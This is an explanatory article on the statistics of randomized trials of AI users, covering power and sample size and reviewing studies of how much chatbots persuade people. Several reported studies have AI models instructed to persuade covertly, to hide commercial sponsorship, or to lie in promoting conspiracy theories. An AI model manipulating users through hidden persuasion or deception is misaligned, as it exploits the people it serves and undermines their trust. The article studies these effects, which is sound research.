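# Statistical power, small effects and differences between people in randomized trials of AI users

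## What does a randomized trial of AI users measure?

In a randomized trial of AI users, researchers assign each participant by chance to a condition, such as a conversation with an AI system or no conversation, and then compare what the groups believe, choose or do. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) contrast such trials with benchmarks, which score a model's output against a fixed set of tests. A benchmark can establish that a model writes well-organized arguments, but finding out whether those arguments change anyone's mind requires testing them on readers.

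The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Ronald Fisher worked out the logic of randomized trials in the 1920s and 1930s, and medicine has long used it to test drugs. Trials of AI users apply it to a new kind of treatment, a conversation partner that says different things to every participant and that its developer may change halfway through the study.

### One participant

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three trials with 76,977 adults in the UK, and their procedure is typical. An invented participant, Maya, signs up through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. She passes a short writing test, reads a consent form and gives her age and other details. Software picks a political issue for her at random. She rates her agreement with three statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100 and writes a few lines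 explaining her view. She is then randomly assigned to the AI condition or the control group. In the AI condition, she chats with a language model instructed to argue for a set position. She has to stay for two turns and can continue for up to ten; the average was seven turns and nine minutes. Immediately afterwards, she rates the same statements again. Members of the control group also rate the statements twice, but have no persuasive conversation in between.

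Suppose Maya's rating is 40 before and 52 after. These two ratings don't show how much of the 12-point rise the AI caused. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of someone who takes an aspirin for a headache and credits the aspirin when the headache goes away, although it might have gone away by itself. Maya's rating might also have risen without the AI, because writing out her reasons made her think again, or because few people can place themselves on a 100-point scale the same way twice.

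### The rating nobody sees

Maya has two possible later ratings, $Y(1)$ if she has the conversation and $Y(0)$ if she doesn't. Statisticians call these her *potential outcomes*. The effect of the conversation on her is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. Researchers can observe only one of the two ratings, because she can't both have the conversation and not have it on the same afternoon.

Here are six invented people, with both ratings filled in as if by an all-knowing observer.

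| Participant | Rating with AI conversation | Rating without | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 52 | 50 | +2 |
| Ben | 70 | 50 | +20 |
| Carla | 31 | 35 | −4 |
| Dev | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Elif | 45 | 40 | +5 |
| Finn | 82 | 75 | +7 |

The mean of the last column, 5 points, is the *average treatment effect*, which is the mean outcome if everyone got the AI condition minus the mean if everyone got the comparison condition. For $n$ people, it is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i [Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)]$.

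No real trial produces the full table. A trial can estimate the average effect, but not the effect on each person. Say a lottery assigns Maya, Carla and Finn to the AI and the other three to the control group. The researchers record 52, 31 and 82 (mean 55) in the AI group and 50, 60 and 40 (mean 50) in the control group. The gap of 5 happens to equal the true average effect. But the data don't show Ben's 20-point effect, and the same six numbers would also fit if the AI had moved everyone by 5.

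If the lottery had put Ben, Dev and Finn in the AI group, the gap would have been 29 points, and with the groups swapped it would have been −19. Six people can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and the gaps across all 20 average exactly 5. Random assignment removes any systematic tilt towards one group, so a single estimate can still be wrong, but only by chance, and researchers can calculate the likely size of that error.

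Without random assignment, a comparison of treated and untreated people can get even the sign of the effect wrong. Ding simulates 500 patients whom a treatment harms by about half a unit on average. If a doctor can foresee the effect on each patient and treats only those it won't harm, the treated patients do 2.17 units better on average than the untreated. If the doctor flips a coin instead, the difference is −0.55, close to the true effect. People may also choose whether to use a chatbot based on what they expect to get from it, which is a good reason to distrust simple comparisons of users with non-users.

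All this assumes that one person's outcome doesn't depend on anyone else's assignment and that the treatment is one well-defined thing. Both assumptions are harder to meet when the treatment is AI. Kelly and colleagues warn of spillovers within teams and classes, control participants who use a model anyway, and model updates during the study. They advise researchers to keep the model version fixed and monitor what participants actually use.

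### How far off chance can put the answer

Six people are far too few, so this example uses an invented trial of 400 people, in which 200 talk to the AI and 200 do not. The later ratings average 55 in the AI group and 50 in the control group. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread between people, is 20 points within each group.

The estimate is 5 points. Its *standard error* is the typical distance between a trial's estimate and the true value that comes from chance alone. For the mean of one group it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group's size, here 20/√200, or about 1.4. The gap between two groups carries the error of both, which gives √(1.4² + 1.4²), or about 2 points. (Researchers can usually shrink this by adjusting for the earlier rating, as Hackenburg and colleagues do.)

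A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so here it runs from 1.1 to 8.9 points. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% describes the method rather than any single interval, which either contains the true effect or doesn't. If researchers ran very many valid trials and computed an interval from each, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect.

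The *P value* here is about 0.012. If the conversation had no effect, and every other assumption of the analysis held, chance would produce a gap of at least 5 points in either direction about 1.2% of the time. Researchers would call the result *statistically significant* because 0.012 is below the customary cut-off of 0.05, but it would not meet the stricter cut-off of 0.005 that Kelly and colleagues want for novel causal claims. The P value does not mean there is a 1.2% probability that the AI has no effect, though many trained people read P values that way. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, clinicians, researchers and statisticians interpret these numbers, and found persistent misunderstandings in all the groups.

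A significant result when the true effect is zero is a *false positive*. With a cut-off of 0.05, one in twenty trials of a treatment with no effect produces one. A non-significant result when there is a real effect is a *false negative*. *Power* is the probability that a trial gives a significant result when a true effect of a stated size exists. For 200 people per group, the textbook chapter *How big a sample do I need?* gives power as 17% for an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, 51% for 0.2 and 85% for 0.3. In the invented trial, those effects are 2, 4 and 6 points. A trial of a given size therefore has no single power, because power depends on the size of the effect.

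Researchers therefore often quote the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true effect that a trial would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. It is about 2.8 standard errors, because an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for 80% of estimates to be significant. In this trial, the minimum detectable effect is 5.6 points. A smaller estimate can still be significant, as the trial's estimate of 5 points was. If the true effect were 5 points, the estimate would be significant about 70% of the time.

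Greenland and colleagues calculate that even if two identical trials each have 80% power and the effect is real, both will have significant results only 64% of the time. In 32% of cases, one result will be significant and the other not, and people will wrongly describe the two as conflicting.

### Points, people and standard deviations

Researchers report effects in three units, whose names they use inconsistently. *Scale points* measure movement on a rating scale, usually from 0 to 100. *Percentage points*, in careful use, measure a change in the share of people who support or do something. *Standard deviation (SD) units*, often called Cohen's *d*, are the effect divided by the spread between people, which allows rough comparison between outcomes with different scales.

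The table shows the same shift of 5 scale points on three invented issues, assuming that ratings follow a bell curve and that anyone with a rating above 50 is a supporter.

| Invented issue | Mean rating | Spread (SD) | Scale points | Share in support | SD units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public evenly split | 50 → 55 | 20 | +5 | 50% → 60% (+10 percentage points) | 0.25 |
| Unpopular policy | 30 → 35 | 20 | +5 | 16% → 23% (+7 percentage points) | 0.25 |
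| Split, but opinions close together | 50 → 55 | 10 | +5 | 50% → 69% (+19 percentage points) | 0.50 |

The share changes most when many people start just short of the cutoff. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), AI models argued for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants and against a $15 minimum wage. The two effects were similar on a five-point agreement scale, at 0.57 and 0.52 of a step, but the share of people changed by 20.3 percentage points on tuition and 13.6 on the minimum wage. The starting positions probably explain the difference. Participants averaged 2.8 on tuition, near the middle, but 4.2 on the minimum wage, so many could move a step against it and still be in favor.

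The unit of measurement can change which of two models ranks higher. On the minimum wage, xAI's Grok 4 moved a larger share of people than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (12.7 against 11.7 percentage points), but GPT-4.1 moved the average rating further (0.52 of a step against 0.46). These gaps are small and may be due to chance, but if only one outcome were published, the ranking would depend on which one it was.

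Hackenburg and colleagues use "pp" for movement on their 0–100 scale, and Chen, Kalla and Le use "scale points" for shares of people. The two terms should be swapped. An effect of "10pp" on a rating scale does not mean that ten people in a hundred changed sides. This ambiguity goes away when the outcome is an act. In the trials in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an AI tried to get participants to sign a real UK petition. Each person either signs or doesn't, so the effect is a difference in the share of people who sign.

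### Compared with what?

A trial can only measure how persuasive AI is compared with something else. The tuition experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le includes all the usual comparisons. Some participants talked to one of four AI models, some watched a short campaign-style video of a real person making the case, and some watched a video unrelated to politics.

- AI against the unrelated video: 20.3 percentage points more support.
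- AI against the campaign video: 6.8 percentage points (20.3 minus 13.5).
- The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, against the weakest, Grok 4: 3.6 percentage points (22.4 minus 18.8).

All of these comparisons use the same trial and the same outcome. The comparison with an unrelated video estimates the effect of talking to a persuasive AI on people who would otherwise have heard no argument. A campaign deciding whether to replace its advertisements needs the 6.8-point difference between AI and the campaign video, and someone asking whether the choice of model matters needs the 3.6-point difference between models. A small difference between models is not evidence that any of them is harmless, because even Grok 4, which came last, beat the campaign video by 5.3 points.

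The chatbot and the advertisement also differed in length, format and author. The tuition video lasted 43 seconds, whereas participants could talk to the chatbot for up to 500 seconds. The result doesn't show how a human would do with the same eight minutes of conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues separated format from author by giving some participants a 200-word message written by GPT-4o. A conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 scale points further than the message did.

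Comparisons are less reliable when the two groups come from different trials. A technical fault showed a blank page in place of the minimum-wage advertisement, so Chen, Kalla and Le used a figure from an earlier study, 9.7 percentage points. It fell to 5.9 after they reweighted it to match their own participants. The AI average of 13.6 is higher than both figures, but people were not randomly assigned between the two studies, and the size of the AI's lead depends heavily on the reweighting.

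The "no conversation" condition also varies between trials. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), the no-message group read a fictional short story, while other groups got expert-written material, a single AI message or a chatbot. In the petition trials, the control group did talk to an AI, through the same interface, about neutral topics such as recycling. That design separates the effect of the attempt to persuade from any effect of chatting with an AI.

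### Assigned to the AI, or actually using it

Outside online surveys, many people don't use the treatment they are offered. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, offered randomly chosen patients at a large Chinese hospital access to a chatbot before their appointments. Only 17% of those offered access used it. The researchers compared everyone who was offered access, including those who never used it, with everyone who was not. They found that the offer cut the share of visits ending in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 87%.

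That is an *intention-to-treat effect*: the effect of being assigned to a condition, whether or not the person received the treatment. It includes the 83% who never opened the chatbot because only the offer was randomized. Patients chose whether to use the chatbot, and those who did were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital. Comparing them directly with everyone else would bring back the perfect doctor's problem.

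The effect on users can still be calculated. If the offer changes prescriptions only through use, the 17% of patients who used the chatbot account for the whole 4.6-point effect, and the effect among them is 4.6/0.17, or 27 percentage points. The 4.6-point effect is the relevant one for a hospital deciding whether to offer the chatbot. The 27-point effect describes people who use it when offered, and may not apply to other patients. The trial also included doctors none of whose patients had access, to check whether the offer affected other patients. Patients without access fared the same with either set of doctors, so there was no sign that the chatbot changed how doctors treated them.

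Dropout is harder to correct for than noncompliance, because an intention-to-treat analysis needs outcomes for everyone assigned. In a trial of giving up AI assistants, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 81% of the treatment-group members who finished had fully complied. Researchers can handle noncompliance by analyzing people as assigned. But of the 625 people who entered the trial, 86% of the treatment group and only 74% of the control group completed the final survey, so the remaining groups may no longer be alike. The analysis used a statistical model that assumes the missing answers are predictable from the recorded ones. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, filled in the missing outcomes by assuming that the dropouts had not changed their minds at all, and reached substantively the same results.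 The deactivation trial's results depend much more on its assumption about missing answers, because a fifth of the sample is missing.

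## How large are the effects of AI systems on their users?

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured two effects of AI in the same sample of American voters. One conversation with a chatbot that openly argued about an economic policy moved the share of supporters 21 percentage points towards the side it argued. Eight weeks with a chatbot that slipped in arguments whenever the subject came up moved it by 1 point. A general estimate of "a few percentage points" would fit neither result, though it does fit some other comparisons, such as the difference between two versions of a model or what remains of a conversation's effect after a month.

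### One conversation against none

Most of the large trials compare people who have just talked to a persuasive AI with people who had no persuasive conversation. The largest are the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, whose procedure Maya followed. These trials covered 19 models and 707 political issues.

A conversation moved ratings by about 9 scale points on average. The average was about 6 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Much of the effect didn't require a conversation. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, and one from GPT-4.5 moved them 6.9.

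Changing the AI or its instructions alters its effect on people by a few points, which is less than the effect of using the AI at all. In a head-to-head comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version. Telling the model to provide a lot of information added 2.3 points to the effect of a basic instruction to be persuasive, and giving it personal details about the participant added 0.4 points.

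Views on a presidential race are probably harder to move than views on most of 707 policy statements. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments, for which the researchers publicly filed their hypotheses and analysis before seeing the outcomes. In the American election experiment, more than 2,000 adults rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, talked to an AI that argued for one of them, and rated their preference again. David Rand, a senior author, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that the shift was "on the order of a couple of percentage points", meaning points on the scale, not shares of voters. He called this "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign ads.

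The shifts were larger among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles who discussed their own countries' elections. The largest were in the smallest experiment, in which 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. Familiarity with the subject may explain this order, since voters had heard about Trump for years and about the psychedelics measure for months at most. But the experiments also differed in country, date and sample, and none randomly assigned people to a familiar or unfamiliar subject.

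Conspiracy theories are a third subject with many trials. Velez and colleagues cite the AI Trials Observatory (November 2026), which is Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg's continuously updated review of randomized trials. Across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 SD on average. If we assume that the political ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 9-point effect on political issues is 0.36 SD, so the two effects are probably of similar size.

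AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each discussed with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the AI to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Both instructions changed average belief substantially. When the researchers told the AI to give only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting the theories. A pooled average for "conversations with AI" therefore depends on what researchers told the AI to do, and in most trials in this area they told it to correct false beliefs.

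The size of the effect also depended on the outcome measured. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts about the theory. Both AIs had changed what people believed, but the AI that argued against the theory had a large effect on these posts, while the AI that argued for it had little effect.

### When the outcome is an action

The trials in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* measured whether participants signed a petition, which takes more effort than moving a slider. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step. In the first trial, with 8,000 responses, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, with 9,950 responses and a new set of persuasion strategies,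 the increase was 19.7 points.

Other actions changed less. In the first trial, participants who had talked to the persuasive AI donated 8 pence more to the organization behind the petition. They also made 2.3 more clicks in a task that let them raise money for the organization by clicking on a screen up to 100 times. The effect on clicks was no longer significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty, one of eight in the trial.

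Changes in attitudes barely tracked changes in behavior. In the second trial, signing rose by 19.7 points, but participants' rated support for the petition rose by only 0.15 SD. The correlation between how much a version of the AI changed attitudes and how many signatures it produced was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first trial, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither correlation was significant.

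The correlation of 0.05 is only weak evidence that effects on attitudes and effects on signing are unrelated. With 15 data points, its 95% interval is roughly −0.5 to 0.5, which leaves room for a moderate link in either direction. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, so there was little variation for attitudes to predict. Still, supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst of the eight for getting signatures, which is a good reason to measure behavior directly when studying AI's effects on it.

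The largest effect in percentage points comes from a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In it, 2,012 frequent e-book readers each picked a Kindle book to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalog as sponsored, so about 20% of participants would have picked a sponsored book by chance. Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, and others talked to one of five AI models.

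| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% (18.3 to 26.5) |
| AI chat, sponsored books shown first in neutral words | 26.8% (22.5 to 31.2) |
| AI chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% (56.4 to 65.9) |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% (50.6 to 60.4) |
| AI chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% (35.9 to 45.5) |

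The gap between the persuading AI and the search page is 38.8 percentage points. The chat format explains little of this gap, because a chat that only listed sponsored books first did not differ significantly from the search page. The result for the AI that hid its intent was still 18.3 points higher than for the search page.

But a book is an easy choice to change. Few participants can have started with a firm preference among so many titles, and when offered $1 instead of the book they had chosen, between 61% and 70% took the dollar. People choosing a mortgage or a doctor might be much harder to steer. Still, the trial shows that AI can have effects of far more than a few percentage points when people have little reason to prefer one option over another.

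### AI against human persuaders

Published averages conflict on how AI compares with human persuaders, such as the canvassers people might talk to instead. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared the two directly. AI and humans persuaded about equally well, with an average difference of 0.02 SD in favor of AI (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09).

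The studies behind the average of zero also disagree with each other. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variation between results is beyond what chance would produce. Their search ended in May 2025, and many of the AI systems in the studies were already old by then. Of the 12 estimates, five were for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven were for a single written message rather than a conversation. Two were based on ratings of how effective a message seemed, and a message can seem effective without changing anyone's mind.

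Newer models in live conversations were more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated one of ten policy statements from 0 to 100, spent about 14 minutes exchanging text messages with an AI or a human, and rated the statement again. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

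The researchers tried hard to find humans who could beat the AI. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and kept about the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They let these debaters choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Later they gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. For another experiment, they recruited professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

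| Human persuaders | Effect on ratings, in scale points (95% interval) | How much further the AI moved ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

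The AI's lead over skilled humans is therefore about 4 to 6 points, while its effect compared with the control group is nearly 14. The lead seems to come from the speed and length of the AI's replies, which averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

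In the last experiment, the AI and the canvassers asked participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). Hackenburg and colleagues report these amounts as percentage points of the bonus, which a reader could mistake for the share of people who gave. That share was only 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers (2.6 to 9.5), and much of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts.

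### How long the effects last

All the attitude effects above come from ratings made within minutes of the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first of their 2025 trials again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. That is 3 to 4 scale points, so "a few points" is about right for a policy issue a month after one conversation. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

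The trials of expert persuaders had the longest follow-up. Between 5 and 10 months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same statements again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 scale points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could no longer distinguish from zero. The difference between the AI's effect and the humans' had shrunk to 1.5 points. For donations, the researchers asked participants to make a new decision after about four and a half months, and detected no effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

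Persistence also helps distinguish real opinion change from politeness. Participants who have just finished a conversation may guess what the researchers hope to see and adjust their ratings to oblige. The 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues argues that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain this way. The argument is sound for the part of the effect that lasts, but we still don't know how much of the rest was real opinion change that faded and how much was politeness.

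### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Researchers in these trials also pay participants to talk with the AI, which guarantees that the conversation takes place. In the election experiments, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Velez and colleagues wanted to know what an AI company could achieve by quietly changing its chatbot's instructions while users talked about whatever they liked.

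They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They sent invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 people enrolled. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the service. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups for the next eight weeks:

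- The covert group (1,422 people) used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The overt group (632 people) also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Basic income was a favorable topic for the chatbot because few Americans have settled views on it and it fits naturally into talk about jobs, money or automation. To keep users from noticing the campaign, the hidden instruction allowed only one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation, and only where they fitted. The researchers paid everyone $4 for each week with at least ten conversations to keep them using the service.

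At the end, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income, which the researchers combined into an index. The response rate was about 81% in every group. Because the overt group had not yet had its special conversation, the researchers added it to the control group for the first comparison. The covert group's views had moved 0.034 SD towards the side the chatbot argued, or 0.05 of a step on a five-point scale. The 95% interval runs from just below zero to 0.069. Velez and colleagues call the effect statistically significant based on a preregistered one-sided test, which looks only for movement in the predicted direction. None of the seven surveys during the eight weeks, each with one question on basic income, showed a significant effect.

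The overt group then had its one conversation, while the others talked about autumn. The overt group's conversation moved the index by 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41), about half a step on the five-point scale.

To make these numbers easier to picture, the researchers treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot proposal, counting support as a yes and any other answer as a no. The covert arguments shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the overt conversation shifted it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

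### Why the covert arguments did so little

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to hear about basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested topics to its home page, making the same changes for all groups. By the end, only 60% of the covert group had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income. The chatbot brought it up in about 3.4% of conversations.

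Low exposure is only part of the explanation. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51, as in the hospital trial, gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on those who heard it because of their assignment (the paper's more precise figure is 0.068, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136). That is less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation.

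More exposure didn't increase the effect much either. The researchers replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the subject would come up. The third of participants with the highest predictions had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the lowest, but the chatbot had no larger effect on them.

Weak models can't explain this result, because in a separate survey experiment with 1,000 people, one overt conversation about basic income moved views by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. An earlier test on the service itself used a similar hidden instruction to present social media favorably, but participants were paid to discuss that subject. Their views moved by 0.17 SD (0.10 to 0.24), and an effect of 0.10 SD remained three weeks later.

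Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark is a much weaker treatment than a conversation devoted to the subject. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences about basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in an overt one. The covert remarks were also a small part of conversations that participants had started for their own reasons about something else.

Timing probably contributes too. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation, whereas people in the covert group might have met their last argument weeks earlier. If the overt effect faded as it did in the 2025 trials, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month. Among the quarter of respondents who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect on those exposed of 0.14 SD, twice the figure for the whole sample. They chose this analysis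 after seeing the data, and they warn against interpreting the result causally because the groups depend on how people behaved during the trial. But it suggests that the tenfold gap between 0.034 and 0.36 is partly due to when the researchers measured the effects.

The researchers state limits that suggest the effects could be smaller or larger outside the trial. A more prominent or polarized issue would probably have produced even smaller effects, and the payments and added features created more openings for persuasion than normal use would. But a determined company could increase the effects by training a model to persuade, rather than just instructing it to, or by having it argue more forcefully. The trial also covers only one issue, and its participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. The researchers canceled a second survey planned for four weeks later because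 the first effect was so small, so nobody knows whether the covert effect lasted.

Pushing harder would put users off. Even with the restrained instruction, people in the covert group were more likely than the control group to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were between 0.11 and 0.13 SD, several times the effect on their views about basic income.

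How far the result extends to other kinds of influence depends on how often users raise the subject themselves. They rarely raise politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. But a user who asks for a shopping recommendation has already raised the subject, which gives the AI a chance to steer the choice. The book trial may therefore be a better guide to everyday use than the political survey experiments, even though its participants were also paid.

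### Effects by comparison

The table gives each effect in its original unit, because converting them to one unit would depend on spreads and starting positions, which differ between trials.

| Comparison | Trial or review | Unit | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Openly persuasive AI against no persuasion** | | | |
| Political issues, average over models | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Scale points | About 9 |
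| Political issues, newer models | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Scale points | About 14 |
| US presidential candidates | Lin and colleagues | Scale points | About 2 |
| Conspiracy beliefs, nine trials | AI Trials Observatory | SD units | 0.45 |
| Basic income, index of views | Velez and colleagues | SD units | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Basic income, hypothetical vote | Velez and colleagues | Percentage points | 21 (17 to 25) |
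| Signing a petition, two trials | *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* | Percentage points | 12.8 and 19.7 |
| **The same comparison, later** | | | |
| Political issues after one month | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Scale points | 3 to 4 |
| Political issues after 5 to 10 months | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Scale points | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| **AI against another form of persuasion** | | | |
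| Human persuaders, studies up to May 2025 | Hölbling and colleagues | SD units | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09) |
| Elite debaters | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Scale points | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | Salvi and colleagues | Percentage points | 38.8 (roughly 33 to 45) |
| **One version of the AI against another** | | | |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 against August 2024 | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Scale points | 3.5 |
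| Instruction to inform against basic instruction | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Scale points | 2.3 (1.8 to 2.8) |
| **Covert arguments in everyday use against none** | | | |
| Basic income, everyone assigned | Velez and colleagues | SD units | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) |
| Basic income, people exposed | Velez and colleagues | SD units | 0.068 (0.000 to 0.136) |
| Basic income, hypothetical vote | Velez and colleagues | Percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) |

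## How many participants does a trial need?

Velez and colleagues measured two effects in the same voters, and detecting them requires trials of very different sizes. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.36 SD, the effect of one open conversation, a simple trial needs about 120 people in each group. To detect 0.034 SD, the effect of eight weeks of hidden arguments, it needs about 13,600 in each. Velez and colleagues had only 2,566 respondents in total for the second comparison, but their estimate was about as precise as one from a simple trial of 12,000. The sample-size formula gives only a starting point, because a trial's design can raise or lower the number needed several-fold.

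### The formula

In a trial with two arms (randomly assigned groups) of $n$ people each, the standard error of the gap between them is $SD \times \sqrt{2/n}$. As before, 80% power requires a true effect of 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). Writing the two parts as $z_{sig}$ and $z_{power}$, the requirement is

$$\text{effect} = (z_{sig} + z_{power}) \times SD \times \sqrt{2/n}$$

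and solving for $n$ gives the number of people per arm:

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{sig} + z_{power})^2 \times SD^2}{\text{effect}^2}$$

*Statistical primer*, a guide to power calculations, gives the same formula, with 1.960 and 0.842 as the conventional values. Twice the square of their sum is 15.7, so the formula becomes $n \approx 15.7 \times SD^2 / \text{effect}^2$.

The stricter cut-off of 0.005 raises the first term, $z_{sig}$, from 1.96 to 2.81 and increases the number of participants needed by about 70%. A one-sided test, which Velez and colleagues used for their main comparison, lowers $z_{sig}$ from 1.96 to 1.645 and reduces the number needed by about 21%, but the researchers then can't claim any movement in the other direction.

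The second term, $z_{power}$, is the margin that protects against missing a real effect by chance. Raising power from 80% to 90% takes a third more people. Giner-Sorolla, Montoya and colleagues (2024), in *Power to Detect What?*, trace the 80% convention to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who thought false positives were about four times as bad as false negatives and so paired a 5% risk of a false positive with a 20% risk of a false negative. Someone checking whether a chatbot harms its users might reasonably weigh the two errors differently.

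The required sample size grows with the square of the spread in outcomes and shrinks with the square of the effect. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, because the standard error must also be halved and it shrinks only with the square root of the number of people.

For a yes/no outcome, $SD^2$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of people who say yes. This is largest, at 0.25, when half of them say yes.

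| Outcome | Effect to detect | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 100, SD of 27 | 10 scale points | 115 |
| | 5 scale points | 460 |
| | 2 scale points | 2,860 |
| | 1 scale point | 11,400 |
| Yes/no, share near 50% | 10 percentage points | 390 |
| | 2 percentage points | 9,800 |
| | 1 percentage point | 39,200 |
| Any scale, in SD units | 0.36 SD | 120 |
| | 0.2 SD | 390 |
| | 0.034 SD | 13,600 |

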